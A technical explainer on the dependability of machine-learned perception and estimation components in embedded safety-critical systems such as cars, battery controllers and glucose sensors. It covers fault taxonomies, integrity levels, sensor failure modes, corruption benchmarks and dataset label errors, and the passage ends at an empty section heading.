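# Dependability of sensor-based learned prediction components in embedded safety-critical systems

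## The chain from sensor to action, and what dependability means

A sensor-based learned prediction component runs sensor readings through a model fitted to data and passes the result to another part of the machine, which acts on it. The fitted model, or learned predictor, is usually a neural network but can be as simple as a regression. Such components detect pedestrians for cars, estimate the charge left in battery packs and find abnormalities in medical images. They are embedded when they run on a computer built into the machine. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines a system as safety-critical when its failure or malfunction can physically harm people, property or the environment.

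### From photons to brakes

In one example, a car travels at 20 metres a second (72 kilometres an hour), with a camera behind the windscreen that records 30 images a second and a computer that brakes when a pedestrian is in the way. Light from the street passes through the lens and falls on a pixel array, a grid of a few million light-sensitive cells. During an exposure of a few milliseconds, each cell builds up electric charge in proportion to the photons that strike it, and a converter turns the charge into a number. An image processor then preprocesses the image. It fills in the colours, corrects lens distortion, compresses the brightness range between deep shadow and headlight glare, and scales the image to the neural network's input size.

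The network is a long, fixed sequence of multiplications and additions with millions of constants, called weights. A training procedure has already adjusted these weights to make the outputs match the labels of a large set of example images as closely as it could. For each new image, the network produces candidate boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" and a score. Ordinary code drops the boxes that score below a threshold, merges those that overlap, and writes the rest to an object list with an estimated distance for each entry. The braking software compares this list with those from previous images, divides distance by closing speed to get the time to collision, and orders full braking when that time becomes too short.

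The time margin is small. The car moves 67 centimetres between two images. If the brakes slow it by 8 metres per second squared, a fair value for a dry road, it needs 25 metres to stop. If a pedestrian first enters the object list at 30 metres, the car has 5 metres to spare, which it covers in a quarter of a second, or about seven images. Confirming the detection and building up brake pressure both use part of that time.

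A chain can also begin with simpler sensors than a camera. No sensor directly measures how much charge a battery cell still holds, so a battery controller infers it from voltage, current and temperature. A small model, fitted to laboratory records of cells charging and discharging, can estimate the charge as a percentage from the last few minutes of those readings. The controller uses this estimate to decide how much current the pack may deliver or accept. The input is a handful of numbers, whereas a camera supplies millions, and the true charge changes slowly, so a wildly wrong estimate is easy to spot by comparing it with the previous one. However, the relation the model has learned between the readings and the charge changes as the cell ages.

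*Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems* (Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues, 2025) describes a faster chain of the same kind. Its electric motor controller has no sensor for the rotor's angle at higher speeds. Instead, it measures the currents and voltages of the three motor phases, converts them to a two-dimensional form, and feeds them to a neural network that estimates the sine and cosine of the angle. The test motor was rated at 6,000 revolutions a minute. At that speed, an otherwise correct angle delivered one millisecond late is off by 36 degrees, because the rotor has kept turning.

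That is one reason the embedded setting matters. A program in a data centre can use more memory, run longer on a hard case or pass it to a person. The car's computer has a fixed amount of memory, can use only as much power as its small sealed housing can shed as heat, and must finish with one image before the next ones pile up. No operator watches for odd results and restarts it. The computer must also keep working for years. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) puts the operating phase of industrial safety systems at 10 to 30 years, sometimes more. A car also has a long service life, during which heat, frost and vibration wear on solder joints, connectors and lenses. Even a flawless model must be implemented carefully on such a computer. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by engineers from aviation, rail and car companies, lists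 floating-point effects and unpredictable response times among the concerns.

### Fault, error, failure

The vocabulary of dependability is older than the learned predictors. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines dependability as the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted". It adds a second definition as a test, under which a system is dependable if it avoids failures more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. A learned predictor can meet either definition without the other, since the first requires a justification for trust and the second a limit on failures. For example, a detector might perform very well for years even though its makers have no sound argument that it would.

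Dependability has five attributes. Reliability is continuity of correct service, and availability is readiness for it. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings. Integrity is the absence of improper alterations to the system, and maintainability is the ability to undergo repair and modification. Avižienis and colleagues point out that some of these attributes conflict. For example, a detector that shuts itself down in every shower will not brake for a reflection in a puddle, but it leaves the driver without help in the rain, when help is most useful.

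Avižienis and colleagues also define a sequence in which a fault is a cause, an error is the wrong internal state it produces, and a failure is wrong service that reaches whoever depends on it. Suppose a particle of cosmic radiation strikes the car's memory and changes one bit of one weight. The strike is the fault and the altered weight is the error. The error may have no effect, either because the weight hardly matters for the image at hand or because fresh data overwrites it. But if the wrong value spreads through the multiplications until the pedestrian's score falls below the threshold, the detector sends an object list without the pedestrian, which is a failure. That failure is an external fault for the braking software. The software then wrongly represents the road as empty, which is an error, and the car fails to brake. They call this the chain of threats, in which one component's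 failure becomes the next component's fault.

They also separate content failures, in which the information is wrong, from timing failures, in which it comes too early or too late. A list that includes the pedestrian but arrives half a second late is a timing failure, and that delay is twice the slack available in the example above. Engineers often use "silent failure" to mean that an output is wrong but looks valid and raises no alarm. In the 2004 taxonomy, that would be an unsignaled content failure, while "silent failure" means that no output arrives at all, which is much easier to notice.

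"Error" causes similar confusion. Delseny and colleagues warn that the word has a different meaning in machine learning, where it can refer to the distance between the function a model has learned and the one it should have learned. If a machine-learning engineer reports an error rate of 3 per cent on test images, then in a safety engineer's terms the component fails on 3 per cent of them.

### Broken parts, design mistakes and honest limits

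Faults differ in how they recur. A memory cell may wear out this year in one car and nine years from now in another. According to the consultancy guide *ISO 26262-Compliant Safety Analysis Methods*, ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety in road vehicles, describes random hardware failures as occurring unintentionally during the life of the hardware and following a probability distribution. *SISSA* (2024), a proposal for monitoring vehicle electronics, divides that life into early failures, a steady middle period and wear-out. With data from enough parts over enough hours, engineers can estimate a failure rate.

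A systematic fault is part of the design. If the code that rescales the image mishandles one exposure setting, it does so in every car of the model whenever the camera selects that setting, and the fault is dormant the rest of the time. Replacing the computer with an identical one does not help, because only a change to the design or to the process behind it removes the fault. Under ISO 26262, the probability of a systematic fault is hard to quantify.

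If the sun is low over the road, glare can wash out most of the image and leave the pedestrian as a pale smear. The network, trained on few such images, then gives the pedestrian a low score, even though the hardware and code work as intended. ISO 21448, a companion standard on the safety of the intended functionality, covers this case. The network's weakness is a functional insufficiency, a limit of performance or specification that can cause harm although nothing has broken. The low sun is the triggering condition that turns this weakness into hazardous behaviour. In the battery example, a model fitted to fresh cells has an insufficiency that an old cell on a cold morning can trigger.

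The border with systematic faults is less clear than the existence of two standards suggests. Avižienis and colleagues judge a failure against what the system is for, whatever its written specification says, and on that view a detector that misses people in low sun has a development fault like any other. Its misses also recur as a systematic fault does, since the same pixels yield the same wrong answer in every car in the fleet. The separate category is useful because the remedy is different. Engineers cannot find the low-sun problem with a debugger. They have to search for triggering conditions one by one, then improve the model or restrict where it may work.

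Such a restriction defines the operational domain, the set of conditions in which the system is meant to operate safely. The National Academies give the example of an automated driving system meant only for freeways, in daylight and good weather. A person or a device must then recognise when conditions fall outside that domain, such as when fog comes in, and a learned component used for this also makes mistakes.

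### Hazards and the numbers attached to them

A hazard is a potential source of harm. Lundteigen gives the example of a washing machine, where the hazards are the turning drum and the water, and the hazardous event is the door opening in mid-cycle. For the car, the hazard is the moving vehicle itself, which weighs a tonne and a half. One hazardous event is that the car does not slow down for a pedestrian. Another is that it brakes hard for a shadow when a lorry is close behind. Lowering the detector's threshold makes the first event less likely and the second more likely, because the detector then catches more pedestrians but also mistakes more shadows for pedestrians.

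The rigour a function needs depends on the harm its failure can cause. Safety standards express this as an integrity level: SIL 1 to 4 in IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, ASIL A to D in ISO 26262, and design assurance levels (DAL) E to A in aviation software. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) describes how a car function is assigned its ASIL. Engineers rate the severity of the possible injury, the exposure (how often the situation arises) and the controllability (how well people can still avert the harm). For a pedestrian struck at speed in everyday traffic, they might choose the worst class for severity and exposure. If they expect an attentive driver to normally avert the harm, the function is rated ASIL C. Without a driver it is rated ASIL D, although the detector has not changed.

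Many of these grades come with a target failure rate. Lundteigen gives the IEC 61508 bands, and *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the automotive hardware limits in FIT (failures per billion hours).

| Framework | Grade | Rate per hour | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, high-demand or continuous operation | SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Dangerous failures of the safety function |
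| | SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | |
| | SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | |
| | SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | |
| ISO 26262 | ASIL B and C | 10⁻⁷ (100 FIT) | Random hardware failures that violate a safety goal |
| | ASIL D | 10⁻⁸ (10 FIT) | |
| Large aeroplanes | Catastrophic condition | 10⁻⁹ | Average probability per flight hour |

The last row concerns catastrophic conditions. *AC 25.1309-1B*, a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) circular on how manufacturers can show that aircraft systems are safe, defines these as conditions that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aeroplane. They must be "extremely improbable", so rare that nobody expects one in the whole operating life of all aeroplanes of that type. *AC 25.1309-1* equates this with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The FAA's fail-safe concept also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, whatever its probability.

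A failure rate of 10⁻⁸ an hour means one failure in about 11,000 years of continuous running for a single car, but four failures a year across a million cars that each drive 400 hours a year. Several parts have to share this allowance. *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* (2024) starts from 10 FIT (10⁻⁸ failures an hour) for the complete chipset and divides it among the parts according to chip area. The small processor that runs the neural network gets between 0.12 and 0.27 FIT, depending on its size.

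The ISO 26262 figures limit random hardware failures, so none of them applies to the low-sun miss. Scholz and colleagues note that for software, the standard sets no failure rate and instead prescribes development and verification methods. Lundteigen similarly notes that the failure rate calculated under IEC 61508 leaves out some kinds of failure, and that the safety integrity level exists partly to impose stricter requirements on design, software work and procedures than a rate alone could.

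People still compare learned predictors with these targets. Lohn calculates that a classifier handling ten images a second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to have fewer than one failure in a thousand hours, the loosest numerical target in aviation. The pedestrian detector processes 108,000 images an hour, so a target of 10⁻⁸ failures an hour would allow an error on about one image in ten trillion. The National Academies compare 97.0 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, with an expected error rate of 10⁻⁹, and conclude that existing machine-learning methods alone cannot close the gap.

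These calculations are rough. ImageNet tests whether a model can pick the right label from a great many kinds of object, which is a different task from finding people on a road. Accuracy is measured per image, while the targets are set per hour, and the car travels 67 centimetres during one missed image, which seldom leads to a collision. The targets also apply to whole functions, which can include other sensors and checks. The comparison therefore does not show how dangerous a particular detector is. It does support the National Academies' more modest conclusion that designers have to reach the target with a system whose learned part will not reach it by itself.

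### Engineering from requirements and engineering from data

Safety engineers traditionally follow the V-model. They break requirements into designs and code down the left arm of the V, then test each level against the requirement it came from up the right arm. Lohn describes conventional braking software in these terms. Designers decide how the car will respond to radar readings and speed and write those decisions into code, and reviewers check the code against the decisions.

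The stepwise refinement of requirements stops at a learned predictor. A team can require a detector to report every pedestrian within 40 metres and test it against that requirement, but nobody can break the requirement down into rules about pixel values or trace it to a particular weight. According to the National Academies, "the specification for each learning component is a set of training examples". Engineers therefore specify how many images they need and how the images must vary, for example in distance, clothing, weather and light. They train on a first batch, plot accuracy against the amount of data, and extrapolate the curve to estimate how much more data a given accuracy would require. Their choice of accuracy is partly economic, because they weigh the cost of more data against the cost of catching the remaining mistakes elsewhere in the system. A separate team should write its own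 data requirements for verification, so that cases the first team overlooked are not automatically missing from the test data too.

If a network's weights no longer change after training, its response to every possible image is fixed before the car leaves the factory, just as programming fixes the response of ordinary code. However, no document describes the network's responses. Some accounts overstate the contrast with classical software, such as Lohn's statement that an AI makes its decisions during use, after testing is over. Delseny and colleagues are more accurate when they write that data determine the behaviour of a learned component, while instructions determine that of a classical one.

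The data cannot describe it completely either, since no one can collect an example of every possible image. Safety then depends on smoothness, the assumption that an input between two training examples should receive an answer between their answers. It also depends on the examples varying in every way that matters, which the National Academies conclude engineers cannot check before deployment. In practice, designers and regulators set the operational domain, and the training data may not cover all of it. For example, a manufacturer can win approval for a detector in all daytime city traffic after training it on images that contain hardly any people in wheelchairs. The National Academies committee obscures this gap in one passage by equating "operational domain" with the conditions that the training data cover.

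## How sensors fail and what the model then receives

Training images mostly come from clean, working cameras in good light. Once the system is in service, dirt, weather, ageing and loose connectors alter the readings that reach the learned predictor. In the chain of threats, a wrong reading is a failure of the sensor and an external fault for the predictor. The harm depends on how large the deviation is, how long it lasts and whether any downstream component can detect it.

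### Failures as changes to a signal

*Generic Sensor Failure Modeling for Cooperative Systems* (Jäger, Zug and Casimiro, 2018) defines a sensor's error at time step k as f(k) = y(k) − x(k), where y(k) is the reading and x(k) is the true value. Most named sensor failures can be described by simple rules for how y differs from x.

| Failure | Reading | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Offset | y(k) = x(k) + b | A distance sensor always reads 10 cm too long |
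| Drift | y(k) = x(k) + r·k | The zero point of a battery's current sensor creeps over months |
| Scaling error | y(k) = a·x(k) | A dirty lens passes 80% of the light (a = 0.8) |
| Noise | y(k) = x(k) + n(k), with n random | Grain in a night image |
| Saturation | y(k) = min(x(k), m) | The sun drives a pixel to its maximum m |
| Stuck value | y(k) = c | A broken pixel stays white |
| Dropout | no y(k) arrives | A cable works loose |
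| Delay | y(k) = x(k − d) | An image arrives d steps late |

Dropouts are easy to notice. A stuck value stands out only when the true signal should be changing. An offset leaves the readings smooth and believable, and only a comparison with another source of information exposes it.

Manufacturers describe these errors in varying detail. Jäger, Kirchheim and colleagues, in *Multi-Dimensional Failure Modeling for Shared Data in Cooperative Systems* (2020), distinguish four grades: a perfect sensor, a sensor with a guaranteed error bound such as ±2 centimetres, a sensor with a model of its errors, and a sensor about which nothing is known. An engineer who has only a bound must allow for the largest error at all times. An error model lets the engineer be less cautious, provided that it describes rare large errors accurately.

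The generic model of 2018 adds up several failure types:

f(k, x) = Σ sₙ(k, x) · mₙ(k, x) · pₙ

For each type n, the switch sₙ is 1 while the failure is active and 0 otherwise. The pattern pₙ is the shape of the error over time, such as a spike or a plateau, and mₙ is a random factor that sets its height. The time between occurrences and their duration are also random. All these distributions can change with the sensor's operating time and the true value, so a sensor may, for example, fail more often at long range.

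Jäger and colleagues tested the generic model on an infrared distance sensor, the Sharp GP2D12. They held the sensor at five known distances from a wall, between 21 and 56.5 centimetres, and took a reading every 39 milliseconds. Nothing moved, so every change in the readings was error. A search program looked for recurring shapes in the error. Shapes lasting roughly 2 to 7 seconds explained 12.4 per cent of it and shorter ones 63.9 per cent, which left 23.7 per cent as noise in single readings. The program found 47 failure types and merged similar ones, leaving 18 that still explained 98.8 per cent of the error. A search this flexible will find some shapes by chance, so the comparison on held-back readings matters more than the exact percentages. On those readings, a normal distribution, the usual choice for sensor noise, matched the common small errors about as well as the generic model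 did but did badly on the rare large ones. A neural network trained on the same errors was slightly better on the common errors and worse on the large ones.

The result comes from one sensor facing one wall, but it bears on a common safety measure. Braking software often waits for several consecutive detections before it acts. If 1 per cent of readings were wrong, independently of each other, any three consecutive readings would all be wrong about one time in a million. But an error pattern that lasts two seconds spoils about 50 consecutive readings from this sensor, so waiting for three gives no protection against it.

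### Glare, dirt, weather and broken parts

A separate error model for each pixel would be unmanageable, so work on cameras usually starts from physical causes. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) sorts these causes by whether they arise in the environment, the lens and sensor, the image processing, or the transfer of data to the rest of the system.

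Many camera faults are local versions of the formulas above. Low sun saturates part of the image, and no later processing can recover the detail lost there. *Addressing Camera Sensors Faults in Vision-Based Navigation* (2025) models each grain of dust as a soft-edged dark spot. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025) describes how drops and condensation scatter light, smearing and blurring the image. Fog combines a scaling error with an offset. If a share t of the light from an object gets through and the fog itself has brightness A, the pixel reads t·x + (1 − t)·A instead of x. Because t shrinks with distance, a pedestrian at 40 metres fades into the grey before one at 10 metres.

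Different faults behind the lens can have similar effects on the image. A damaged focus motor, movement during the exposure and excessive smoothing by the image processor all cause blur, but Becker and colleagues warn that a detector that handles one kind of blur may fail on another. They also list faulty white balance, faulty correction of bad pixels, memory errors and damaged cables.

*A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction* (Sabry, Gorospe and Olaverri-Monreal, 2026) reports a small test in real rain. A camera on a research car recorded a pedestrian for 100 seconds in each of three conditions. The detector, YOLOv4-tiny, found the pedestrian in every image with a dry lens, in 8.3 per cent of images in rain, and in 41.6 per cent when a jet of air kept drops off the lens. At 30 images a second, 8.3 per cent means one detection every 0.4 seconds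 on average, and the car in the braking example has only a quarter of a second to spare. YOLOv4-tiny is small and old, and a newer network might do much better. But the air jet changed only the image, so the improvement suggests that much of the loss came from water on the lens.

Lidar measures distance by timing the reflections of laser pulses, and produces a cloud of points. Fog, rain and snow weaken the pulses, scatter some of them back as false points, and leave fewer points on real objects (*Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment*, 2026). Mirrors can deflect a pulse completely, so that no reading returns (Matos, Bernardino and colleagues, *A Survey on Sensor Failures in Autonomous Vehicles*, 2024). Radar works well in rain, fog and darkness. Its typical faults are false objects, which appear when waves bounce off several surfaces, and interference from other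 cars' radars. Matos and colleagues expect this interference to become a problem as more vehicles carry radar. Designers combine sensors partly because their weaknesses differ.

### Calibration drift and clock errors

A sensor can work correctly and still give the system misleading data if the software uses the wrong values for where the sensor points or when it took its reading. Intrinsic calibration determines a sensor's own constants, such as a camera's focal length. Extrinsic calibration determines its position and angle, and temporal calibration aligns its timing with that of other sensors. A knock, a new windscreen or years of heat and vibration can make the stored calibration values wrong.

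Small errors in a sensor's angle can cause large errors in an object's estimated position. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (2026) tests miscalibration with a rotation of 2 degrees and a shift of 0.2 metres. At 30 metres, 2 degrees moves an object sideways by 1.05 metres, enough to make a pedestrian at the edge of the lane appear to be on the pavement. An error in the vertical angle can be worse. Suppose the software estimates distance from the point where a pedestrian's feet meet a flat road, using a camera 1.3 metres above the ground. If the camera's true angle differs from the stored one by half a degree, a pedestrian at 30 metres can appear to be at almost 38, an error larger than the 5 metres the car had to spare in the braking example.

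A clock offset causes a position error equal to speed times offset. For a car travelling at 20 metres a second, an offset of 50 milliseconds displaces a stationary object by one metre relative to the car. A pedestrian's walking adds only a few centimetres. Software can use the car's speed to correct for a known offset, but an unknown offset causes an error in the distance estimate.

Offsets of this size are realistic. In a roadside installation with two lidars and three cameras, *Hardware-triggered Time Synchronization of Roadside Multi-lidar, Multi-camera Measurement System* (2026) found that the data matched best with the cameras delayed by 30, 50 and 65 milliseconds relative to the lidar, so no single delay would have been right for all three. A lidar that spins ten times a second also takes 100 milliseconds to complete a sweep, during which the car moves two metres, so one timestamp cannot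 be right for every object in the sweep. *CATS-V2V* (2025) therefore matched each object to the camera image taken closest to the moment the laser hit it. This raised the average overlap between lidar and camera positions from 0.37 with timestamp matching alone to 0.46, where 1 is perfect. The centres were still 50 pixels apart on average, down from 62.

Networks that merge camera and lidar data can be very sensitive to such errors. In *AsyncBEV* (2026), the accuracy of two detectors fell dramatically when the offset reached half a second, or ten metres of travel at the speed used here. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a security study, deliberately delayed the data streams. In the worst result it reports, delaying the lidar data by a single frame cut detection accuracy by 88.5 per cent. Unlike the delays caused by an ageing clock,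 an attacker's delays are chosen to do harm. Every reading in these tests was correct in itself, so checking each sensor separately would not have revealed the timing error.

### What a range check can catch

Conventional software screens its inputs with simple rules. It rejects a distance below zero or beyond the sensor's range, a jump no real object could make, and a signal that has stopped varying. Some methods reviewed by Jäger and colleagues compare the mean and variance of recent readings with thresholds. Others predict the next reading and treat a large difference from the observed one as a sign of failure.

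Faults that pass these checks tend to have a predictable effect on a classical controller. Suppose the controller brakes a car when the measured distance to an obstacle falls below a set value. If the sensor overstates the distance by half a metre or one metre, the car starts braking that much closer to the obstacle. An engineer can calculate this in advance and add a margin.

A change in a neural network's output need not be proportional to the change in its input. Range checks will catch a dead camera that sends only black images, but a slightly fogged image passes because every pixel is still a valid number, say between 0 and 255. The image may nevertheless differ from anything in the training data, which is a case of distribution shift. The network's score for a pedestrian may hardly change, or it may fall just below the detection threshold, so that the network misses the pedestrian.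 A US investigation into Tesla's driver assistance is examining this kind of degradation in reduced visibility.

A neural network often tolerates a fault in one of its many inputs, such as a broken pixel, while a similar fault would disable a controller that relies on a single reading. But an offset that leaves the readings plausible can mislead either kind of system. For example, some battery cells have almost the same voltage across the middle of their charge range, so an error of a few millivolts can cause a large error in the estimated charge, whether a learned model or a hand-written table converts voltage to charge.

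### Corruption benchmarks

Nobody can derive how a network will respond to a degraded image, so researchers measure it. ImageNet-C established the method in 2019 by applying computed noise, blur and weather effects to clean, labelled images at five levels of severity, so that any loss of accuracy comes from the corruption. *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) applied the method to driving videos, using 12 types of camera degradation to turn 10 clean clips into 600 corrupted ones. Newer networks are still affected. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) tested four detectors, three from recent generations of the widely used YOLO family, and all four lost accuracy steadily as severity increased.

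The same severity level can mean different amounts of damage in different collections of corruptions, and a higher level does not always mean more damage. Becker and colleagues applied 59 corruptions from three collections to 5,000 images and measured how much each changed the image. Two of the collections include "Gaussian blur". By one common measure of image fidelity, level 1 in the first does as much damage as level 3 in the second, where level 1 leaves the image unchanged. A simulated fault in brightness correction distorts the image far more at level 1 than at level 2. The simulated camera and circuit-board faults also caused abrupt failures that the standard corruptions represent poorly. A claim that a detector is "robust up to level 3" therefore means little without the name of the corruption and the software that produced it.

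In *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment*, Abou Haidar, Chariot and colleagues (2026) trained networks on clean lidar data to assign every point to a class such as car or pedestrian, then tested them on eight simulated corruptions. The score for each class is the number of points that both the network and the labels assign to it, divided by the number that either assigns to it. The overall score is the average over the classes. The table compares two of the networks, Minkowski and HARP-NeXt, on two datasets recorded with different lidars.

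| Condition | Minkowski, nuScenes | HARP-NeXt, nuScenes | Minkowski, SemanticKITTI | HARP-NeXt, SemanticKITTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 73.5 | 77.1 | 64.3 | 65.1 |
| Fog | 53.6 | 72.2 | 55.9 | 45.8 |
| Snow | 40.4 | 65.6 | 53.3 | 46.0 |
| Missing beams | 68.5 | 67.8 | 56.3 | 57.0 |
| Motion blur | 73.4 | 34.9 | 32.9 | 43.2 |
| Crosstalk | 26.6 | 67.3 | 58.3 | 43.8 |

The networks' scores on clean data are close together and don't predict how each network handles corrupted data. On nuScenes, crosstalk (interference between lidar signals) severely degrades Minkowski's performance and barely affects HARP-NeXt's, while motion blur does the opposite. Both contrasts reverse on SemanticKITTI, so robustness seems to depend on the combination of network, sensor and training data, not just on the network's design. A manufacturer that changes its lidar supplier therefore cannot assume that the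 old test results still hold.

Bad weather also affects cameras and lidar differently. In the simulated weather of *MambaFusion* (2026), two camera-only detectors scored between 20 and 25 in rain but only about 5 in snow, while the better lidar-only detector scored 56 in both. The camera detectors' drop from rain to snow is better evidence of this difference than the gap between the sensors, which is partly an artefact of the task. The detectors must locate objects in three dimensions, and camera-only detectors are much weaker at that even in clear conditions. On another dataset, *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) lists 9 for a camera-only detector and 83 for a lidar-only one.

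Preparing a detector for corrupted data helps somewhat. The method in *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) raised car-detection scores under a mix of six corruptions from 61.0 to 64.4 out of 100 for one detector and from 62.2 to 67.1 for another. It improved scores for 11 of the 12 combinations of dataset, detector and object class. The exception was a pedestrian detector whose score was too low to be useful both before (4.2) and after (3.9).

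### Does simulated damage predict real damage?

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested networks trained on clear street scenes to see whether those that did well on images with 15 computed corruptions also did well on real photographs taken in fog, rain, snow and darkness. Averaged over all the corruptions, the correlation was 0.76, where 1 would be perfect agreement. It was 0.87 for snow but only 0.35 for fog, and 0.27 between simulated brightness changes and real night images. Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog (0.68) better than simulated fog did.

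Synthetic corruptions are good enough for roughly ranking networks but not for establishing safety, so Agnihotri and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the corruptions are a reliable proxy and that researchers need not collect images in bad conditions. With a correlation of 0.35, results in simulated fog account for only about 12 per cent of the variation between networks in real fog, and fog and darkness are conditions in which a driver most needs help. Correlation also concerns only which network is better. Two tests could rank every network identically while one showed twice the loss of accuracy, and a safety argument needs the size of the loss. Simulation is useful for finding weaknesses without collecting new images, but the figures for a particular car have to come from real fog and real rain on its own camera.

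### Glucose sensors that read too low

A plausible offset can do serious harm, as a recent medical recall shows. Many people with diabetes wear a sensor that measures glucose continuously, and they use its readings to decide when to eat and how much insulin to take. In November 2025, Abbott announced that internal testing had found some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors giving incorrect low readings. HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths* reports that about 3 million sensors were affected.

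If the display shows a normal level when the true level is high, the wearer may skip insulin. If it shows a low level, the wearer may eat sugar to correct it. Either decision leaves the blood sugar too high, which can be fatal over an extended period. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) placed the recall in its most serious class in February 2026. The FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall* reports that Abbott had associated 860 serious injuries and seven deaths with the problem by 7 January 2026. The Alabama Board of Medical Examiners' *FDA ALERT* gives the count from eight weeks earlier as 736 injuries and the same seven deaths.

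The fault was in the sensors, not in a learned model, and the recall did not affect the reader devices or the phone apps. A learned predictor would not have protected against the fault. If a model forecasts glucose or recommends a dose from such readings, a false low value looks the same as a true one, and its training data contain plenty of true low values. Unlike fog, which makes an image unusual, a bias can leave a glucose reading completely ordinary, so a range check or a test for unfamiliar inputs may miss it. The FDA advises patients to use a blood glucose meter, which measures the same quantity in a different way, when the sensor's readings do not match their symptoms or expectations.

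The harm depends on the direction of the error. In 2024, Abbott recalled other Libre 3 sensors because they could read too high (Epocrates, *FreeStyle Libre 3 sensors recalled*, 2024). This fault put patients at risk of severe low blood sugar, which can cause seizures and loss of consciousness. No single correction, such as always adding a little to the reading, would have protected patients against both faults.

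## How a learned predictor goes wrong with nothing broken

A pedestrian detector can miss a person even when the lens is clean, the image is sharp and the computer makes no arithmetic errors. The fault then lies in the function that training produced. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, calls this function f and uses g for the function that gives the correct answer for each image. The detector is right about an image x when f(x) = g(x), and a perfect detector would be right about every image in its operational domain.

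### What counts as a pedestrian

The team has a finite set of labelled images instead of a written specification, so it knows g only for those images, and even those values depend on what the annotators took "pedestrian" to mean.

To recheck the pedestrian labels in KITTI, a widely used set of street images, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, replaced the question "Is the object a pedestrian?" with two easier ones, whether it is a real human and what the person is doing. People count as pedestrians if they are walking, running or standing, but not if they are sitting or lying down, and KITTI has a separate class for sitting people. This definition works for a benchmark, but a car must also brake for someone lying in the road. A detector trained on such labels could meet the requirement "detect all pedestrians" and still miss the people least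 able to get out of the way.

Since nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights, Gauerhof (2024), in *Essential properties for safe behaviour of a perception function in automated driving*, proposes explicit links between requirements, data and test results. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI safety in road vehicles, similarly calls for two-way links between each safety requirement and the dataset requirements, according to Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*. A requirement to report people half hidden by parked cars might then lead to a minimum number of training and test images that show such people. An auditor can check that these images exist, but that does not show what the network learned from them.

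### Gaps, rare cases and wrong labels

Delseny and colleagues divide the distance between f and g into three parts. Approximation error arises when the chosen type of model cannot represent g. Estimation error arises because the training data are only a sample. Optimisation error arises when training stops short of the best weights for that sample. Many of the failures below come from the data.

Where training examples are absent, a network still produces an output, which depends entirely on assumptions built into the type of model (Varshney and Alemzadeh, *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, 2016). A pedestrian detector may have such a gap for children, for example if a team records most of its images on weekday mornings in a business district. The detector tested in *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) failed systematically for children. It was also inconsistent for adults, so it was weak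 to begin with, but a city car that misses children is unacceptable however well it detects adults.

A team can close that gap by recording outside a school. Other situations are harder to collect because they are rare. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested a system on 221,068 sequences from more than 2,500 hours of driving, and only 27 of them contained a thunderstorm and one contained hail. *WorkIng* (2026) collected data on highway work zones, where barriers and lorries stand in unusual places. At night, two of its three detectors scored 0.78 out of 1, while the third scored only 0.33, and 0.01 for trailers. The night data contained no pedestrians or too few to evaluate, so there is no night score for pedestrians and the test gives no evidence about detecting a worker on foot in a work zone at night.

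Labels can also be wrong. Penquitt and colleagues found in 2025 that at least 18 per cent of KITTI's pedestrian labels were missing or inaccurate, and that even the best automatic methods for finding such mistakes missed up to 66 per cent of them. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger recheck, in which at least 11 people judged every object in four datasets. The unlabelled objects equalled 57.4 per cent of the original number of labels in KITTI and 8.4 per cent in Cityscapes, another set of street images. The KITTI figure overstates the labelling errors because it includes regions that the original annotators had marked as not to be labelled. Counting only objects that were at least 40 pixels tall and on which the people judging them largely agreed reduced the shares to 2.4 per cent for KITTI and 3.6 per cent for Cityscapes.

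The lower figures may not be the right ones for emergency braking. In KITTI's images, a person 1.7 metres tall is 40 pixels high at about 31 metres, so the stricter count leaves out most people beyond that distance. The car in the braking example needs 25 metres to stop, which is about 6 metres less.

Failing to label a person in the data affects both training and testing. In training, the network learns to treat that person as background. In testing, a miss goes uncounted if the detector overlooks the person, and a correct detection counts as a false alarm. The 2026 recheck changed the detectors' scores but left their ranking largely intact, and, as with simulated fog, a ranking alone is not enough for a safety argument.

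### Incidental cues and distribution shift

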